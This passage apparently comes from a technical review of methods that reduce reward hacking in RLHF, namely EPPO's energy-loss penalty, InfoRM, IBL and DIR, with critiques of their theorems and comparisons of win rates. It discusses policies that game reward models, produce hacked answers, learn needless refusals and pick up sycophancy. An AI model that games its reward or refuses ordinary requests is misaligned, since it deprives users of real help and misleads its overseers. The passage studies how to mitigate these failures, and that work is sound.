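EPPO works with vectors inside the policy instead of the reward model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a vector and puts out another. In the EPPO paper, Miao and colleagues define a layer's energy loss as

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

The L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and "energy" here means this measure of the vector's size. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 2), the norms are 6 and 4, so the energy loss is 2. The researchers average the energy loss over all the tokens in an answer.

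The researchers measured energy loss in four language models, on dialogue and summarization tasks. Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually during PPO, mainly because the output vectors shrank. Answers marked as hacked had the largest increases. Earlier layers sometimes showed similar trends, but these varied more between models and datasets, so the researchers based EPPO on the last layer.

EPPO, short for energy loss-aware PPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score:

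r̂ = r − η |ΔE_SFT − ΔE_current|

Before reinforcement learning, developers compute and store the SFT model's energy loss for each prompt. During training, they compare it with the current policy's energy loss on the same prompt and subtract the absolute difference, multiplied by a weight η, from the reward. The best η was 35 for dialogue and 25 for summarization. With η = 35, a difference of 0.02 lowers the reward by 0.7 points. A fall in energy loss reduces the reward as much as an equal rise, though in practice the researchers saw only rises.

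EPPO bases its penalty on one number per answer, the energy loss, so it constrains the policy much less than a KL penalty does. Very different answers can have the same energy loss, which leaves the policy more room to improve. For the same reason, EPPO would not penalize a hacked answer whose energy loss was normal.

### Does the theory explain energy loss?

Miao and colleagues argue that rising energy loss makes answers less relevant to the prompt. They support this with theorems about I(X; Y), where X is now the prompt and Y the policy's answer. When I(X; Y) is low, the answer depends little on the prompt, as with a stock refusal. The objections below come from working through the proofs in the paper's appendix, not from a published critique.

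Theorem 3 gives an upper limit on this mutual information for any layer, where c is a positive constant:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2c²) + log √(2πc²)

The paper defines α as the average output norm minus the average input norm, which is the negative of the average energy loss. ΔE + α is therefore a prompt's energy loss minus the average, and its expected square is the variance. This means the limit depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, not on how high it is. If three prompts have energy losses of 1, 2 and 3 before training and 11, 12 and 13 afterwards, the variance is 2/3 both times, so the limit doesn't change.

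The researchers conclude from the theorem that more energy loss lowers the limit as long as energy loss is below a threshold of −α. Above the threshold the limit rises, so they caution that the effect there is an open question. But −α is the average energy loss, so the threshold rises with it. Fixing α at its value for the SFT model doesn't solve this, because energy loss during PPO would then rise above the threshold on average, where the theorem gives no reason to expect less relevant answers.

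Two steps in the proof are also doubtful. One uses Jensen's inequality to justify replacing the average input norm with each prompt's own input norm. This would be valid if input and output norms were independent, but a layer computes its output from its input. For example, if every output norm were exactly 2 below its input norm, energy loss would never vary, and the limit would be the same constant however strongly the answers depended on the prompts. The other step treats a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and narrow spike, as if its height were at most 1.

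Theorem 6 uses only the output norm. It replaces E[(ΔE + α)²] with the average squared output norm, so its upper limit on relevance falls when output vectors shrink. However, the proof first derives a tighter limit from the variance of the output norm, then replaces the variance with the larger average square. The tighter limit does not change if all the output norms fall by the same amount. The proof also repeats the doubtful step with the Dirac delta. Even a sound upper limit would not show that shrinking output vectors reduces relevance, because relevance can stay the same while the limit falls.

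The paper also interprets EPPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. This interpretation depends on the assumption that the prompt fully determines the answer, or H(Y|X) = 0, where H(Y|X) is the randomness left in the answer once the prompt is known. But entropy regularization keeps that same randomness from collapsing. The assumption also did not hold in the experiments, because the policies sampled their answers at random.

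The case for EPPO therefore rests on its measurements. To test the link with relevance directly, Miao and colleagues compared energy loss with contextual dependency strength:

(PPL(y) − PPL(y|x)) / PPL(y)

PPL is perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. If an answer has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 5 after the prompt, its score is 0.75. A stock safety warning is nearly as predictable without the prompt, so its perplexity might fall only from 8 to 6, for a score of 0.25. In the three language models they plotted, answers with excessive energy loss had lower scores.

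This is a correlation, and overoptimization could cause both changes without one causing the other. Training with EPPO is a more direct test because it intervenes on energy loss. In those runs, energy loss rose much less and the hacked answers with extreme values largely disappeared. Other penalties that keep the policy close to the SFT model also reduce hacking, so this result alone doesn't establish that energy loss is the mechanism.

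## Which methods win in direct comparisons, and how far can the results be trusted?

InfoRM and EPPO win most of the direct comparisons that the Tao group has run. The main exceptions come from prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, where an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty sometimes matches or beats InfoRM used on its own. InfoRM did much worse in a test by outside researchers.

### InfoRM in simulation

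Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation modelled on Coste and colleagues', using the same gold model and policy sizes and both clean and noisy labels. They compared it against an ordinary reward model, with and without a KL penalty, and against an ensemble that used the UWO rule.

With the largest proxies, the ordinary reward model's gold score fell late in training while its proxy score kept rising. Noisy labels made the fall worse. InfoRM's gold score kept rising with both clean and noisy labels.

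With noisy labels, raising the KL penalty's weight to 0.001 made training with the ordinary reward model more stable and improved the results, but heavier penalties considerably lowered the final gold score. InfoRM ended with a higher score than the penalized runs at every weight tested. It also did better when the training prompts came from Flan, a collection of instruction data the reward model had not seen.

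The paper plots these results as curves without exact scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The experiments on Flan and on smaller reward models also omit the ensemble.

### Results on human preference data

There is no gold score when the preference data come from people, so GPT-4 compared the answers instead. The table shows its judgments on Anthropic-Helpful, a set of ordinary requests for help. The last column counts each tie as half a win, so 50 means the two methods did equally well.

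| Method | Opponent | Policy | Win | Tie | Lose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | UWO ensemble | Vicuna-7B | 43.1% | 33.1% | 23.8% | 59.7 |
| InfoRM | WARM | Vicuna-7B | 41.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 57.8 |
| EPPO | KL penalty | Llama3-8B | 59% | 30% | 11% | 74.0 |
| EPPO | WCO ensemble | Llama3-8B | 48% | 37% | 15% | 66.5 |
| EPPO | WARM | Llama3-8B | 56% | 33% | 11% | 72.5 |
| EPPO | ODIN | Llama3-8B | 61% | 28% | 11% | 75.0 |
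| EPPO | InfoRM | Llama3-8B | 40% | 39% | 21% | 59.5 |

InfoRM came closest to matching EPPO. ODIN did worst against EPPO, perhaps because it corrects only for length, while reward hacking in these experiments also produced needless refusals.

The ensembles and WARM may have been at a disadvantage in the EPPO experiments because they were apparently run without a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues used them with PPO and treated PPO with a KL penalty as a separate baseline. Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization with an ensemble, and Ramé and colleagues also used one with WARM.

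Combining methods helped. EPPO with an InfoRM reward model beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%, with 37% ties, and averaging the weights of several InfoRM models beat ordinary WARM by 47.6% to 17.2%. But neither paper compares the combination with the other method alone, so the results don't show whether adding InfoRM improves EPPO or whether weight averaging improves InfoRM.

The main results of the 2025 extension also leave out EPPO and ODIN, so they don't show whether EPPO or InfoRM with IBL (the penalty on distance in InfoRM's latent space) works better.

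InfoRM's lead also varies between experiments. In the original experiments, which used a Vicuna-7B policy and two helpful prompts for every harmless one, InfoRM beat WARM on Anthropic-Helpful by 41.1% to 25.5%. The extension calls this a "low hacking-risk" setting. With equal numbers of each prompt type and a Llama2-7B policy, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM won by 61.1% to 12.3%. Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, so the prompt mix may explain much of the difference. If so, InfoRM's advantage is largest where ordinary training is most prone to reward hacking.

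### Where a KL penalty holds its own

Anthropic-Harmless contains prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. Policies trained on such prompts often learn to refuse too much, and InfoRM alone is weakest here. The next table gives win/tie/lose rates on this dataset. Both sides in the last column use InfoRM, so that column compares IBL directly with a KL penalty.

| Policy | InfoRM vs ordinary model with KL | InfoRM with IBL vs ordinary model with KL | InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM with KL |
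|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 39.1 / 18.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 34.6 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 39.0 / 27.1 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

InfoRM alone lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B and roughly tied with it on Llama3-8B. Adding IBL turned both results into wins. Results were similar on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts. The training curves help explain why InfoRM needs a penalty here. Its win rate against the SFT model declined somewhat late in training on harmless prompts, but not on helpful ones.

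IBL had only a small advantage over a KL penalty in the last column, with four to six more wins than losses per 100 prompts. The advantage was much larger on Anthropic-Helpful, where IBL won 51–62% of comparisons and lost 13–17%, depending on the policy. This supports the group's argument that a KL penalty blocks useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Part of IBL's advantage may come from using one KL weight for both helpful and harmless prompts. A weight that suits harmless prompts may be too high for helpful ones. On Llama3-8B, the KL penalty seems to have made an ordinary reward model's results worse on helpful prompts. InfoRM beat that model 40.5% to 20.1% without the penalty and 63.1% to 12.1% with it. Tuning a separate weight for each kind of prompt would show how much of IBL's advantage remains.

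On Anthropic-Harmless, EPPO did better against a KL penalty than InfoRM alone did. EPPO clearly beat the KL penalty on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, but the result on Mistral-7B was nearly even, at 36/30/34.

### Accuracy on reward model benchmarks

A reward model can also be tested without training a policy, by checking how often it picks the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a common test of this kind, InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model with all four base models, but by less when the ordinary model was already more accurate:

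| Base model | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9% | 68.7% | 3.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9% | 71.2% | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 78.5% | 1.2 |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the gains on HelpSteer, another benchmark, don't shrink in the same way. Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both gained 2.6 points there. On new examples from Anthropic's preference datasets, InfoRM and the ordinary model were about equally accurate in most cases, which fits the idea that compression mainly helps on unfamiliar data.

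These accuracy gains are small next to the win rates, but even a small difference in accuracy can matter a great deal during reinforcement learning, because the policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates instead of drawing on a fixed set as a benchmark does.

### How reliable are the judgments?

In these experiments, GPT-4 chooses the better answer in each comparison and, in the dialogue tests, also labels answers as hacked. If GPT-4 has a bias that favours one method, it could affect both kinds of evidence. The researchers reduced one known bias, the effect of answer order, by showing GPT-4 every pair in both orders. They acknowledge in the original InfoRM paper that the wording of GPT-4's prompt also affects win rates.

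GPT-4's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain InfoRM's wins over an ordinary reward model, because InfoRM's policies wrote the shorter answers.

Miao and colleagues checked some of EPPO's results with two other judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a pair of human experts who did not know which method had produced which answer. All three judges gave similar verdicts on EPPO against a KL penalty, using Llama3-8B:

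| Judge | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 / 27 / 23 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
| Human experts | 49 / 32 / 19 | 51 / 29 / 20 |

The judges also agreed that EPPO beat a direct length penalty. But these checks don't cover the comparisons with ensembles, WARM, ODIN or InfoRM.

Human experts also checked the hacking labels on 200 dialogue answers and 200 summaries. They agreed with GPT-4's labels on 97.5% of the dialogue answers. GPT-4 could not reliably recognize hacked summaries, so the researchers used InfoRM to label those, and the experts agreed with 95% of its labels. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were hacked. If only 10 of the 200 summaries were hacked, labelling every summary as normal would also be right 95% of the time.

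One comparison with the ensembles and WARM is also weaker because it used InfoRM to detect hacking. To save money, the researchers looked for outliers in InfoRM's latent space instead of asking GPT-4 to label those methods' answers. They concluded that EPPO left fewer hacked answers, but that conclusion depends on InfoRM's outliers reliably indicating hacking for every method.

The baselines were reasonably well tuned. The original InfoRM experiments tested five KL weights and three learning rates, and the main results use the settings that did best against InfoRM. On Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM won 62.0% of comparisons and lost 11.2% against a baseline with a KL weight of 0.1, but won 49.0% and lost 19.5% with the weight of 0.001 used in the main results. EPPO also beat a KL penalty at all five weights tested on Llama3-8B.

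In the EPPO experiments, the researchers tuned EPPO more than ODIN and InfoRM. They chose EPPO's penalty weight from eight values but used the recommended settings for the other two methods. InfoRM's settings came from experiments with a different policy, so tuning them for Llama3-8B might have reduced EPPO's lead.

The results tables also lack margins of error. If a comparison used 200 prompts, chance could shift the gap between wins and losses by about 10 to 12 percentage points in either direction. EPPO's 19-point lead over InfoRM would be larger than that, but chance could easily explain its two-point lead over a KL penalty on Mistral-7B. IBL's lead over a KL penalty on harmless prompts would also be too small to trust for any single policy, although IBL leads for all four. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

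None of the policies has more than 8 billion parameters. The InfoRM paper lists much larger models as untested, and the later experiments did not test them either.

### An outside test of InfoRM

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because nothing in InfoRM's objective says which information must go. Li and colleagues, several of them at Alibaba, propose a more targeted method called DIR. Its objective is to maximize

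I(P; T) − λ I(P; b)

T is the prompt with its two answers, P is the reward model's prediction of which answer people prefer, and b is a label for a known bias, such as which answer is longer. In practice, a small classifier is trained to predict b from the reward model's internal vectors, and the reward model is trained to make this difficult. DIR can remove more complex patterns than ODIN, which only targets linear correlation, but both methods require developers to name the bias first.

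Li and colleagues trained InfoRM and DIR reward models on the same preference data, then used them to optimize two policies with PPO. The benchmark average below covers nine tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, a large Qwen3 model compared each trained policy's responses with those of its starting version.

| Starting policy | Measure | Before RL | InfoRM | DIR |
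|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Benchmark average | 62.83 | 62.80 | 66.20 |
| | ArenaHard win rate | – | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| | Tokens per answer | 754 | 691 | 679 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | Benchmark average | 55.68 | 55.34 | 59.25 |
| | ArenaHard win rate | – | 40.2% | 51.9% |
| | Tokens per answer | 416 | 352 | 360 |

InfoRM did not improve the benchmark average for either policy, and it made the second policy clearly worse on ArenaHard. It did shorten the answers, which supports the Tao group's claim about length.

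DIR's lead on the first policy comes mostly from one benchmark, TriviaQA. The policy's score on it rose from 32.6 before training to 55.9 with DIR, but fell slightly to 30.6 with InfoRM. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the jump may reflect a change in how the policy formats its answers. Without TriviaQA, the averages are 66.6 before training, 66.8 with InfoRM and 67.5 with DIR. On the second policy, DIR's lead does not depend on TriviaQA.

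This test has the same weakness as the Tao group's experiments, because Li and colleagues ran a rival method as a baseline for their own. InfoRM also had less length bias to correct in the preference data, because the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens including the prompt, while the rejected ones averaged 707. A reward model trained on these data without correction still gave higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.53 on a separate benchmark. DIR, which targets length, lowered the correlation only to 0.47.

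InfoRM did better in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to some answers in the training data. In some versions of the data they added the phrase more often to preferred answers, and in others more often to rejected ones. They measured how accurately each reward model chose between answers, with and without the phrase on the rejected one. InfoRM's overall accuracy was 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than an ordinary reward model's in all nine versions. DIR, which had labels showing where the phrase appeared, beat InfoRM in eight of them. InfoRM didn't have those labels, so compression can reduce the effect of a bias that nobody has identified, though it isn't guaranteed to remove it.
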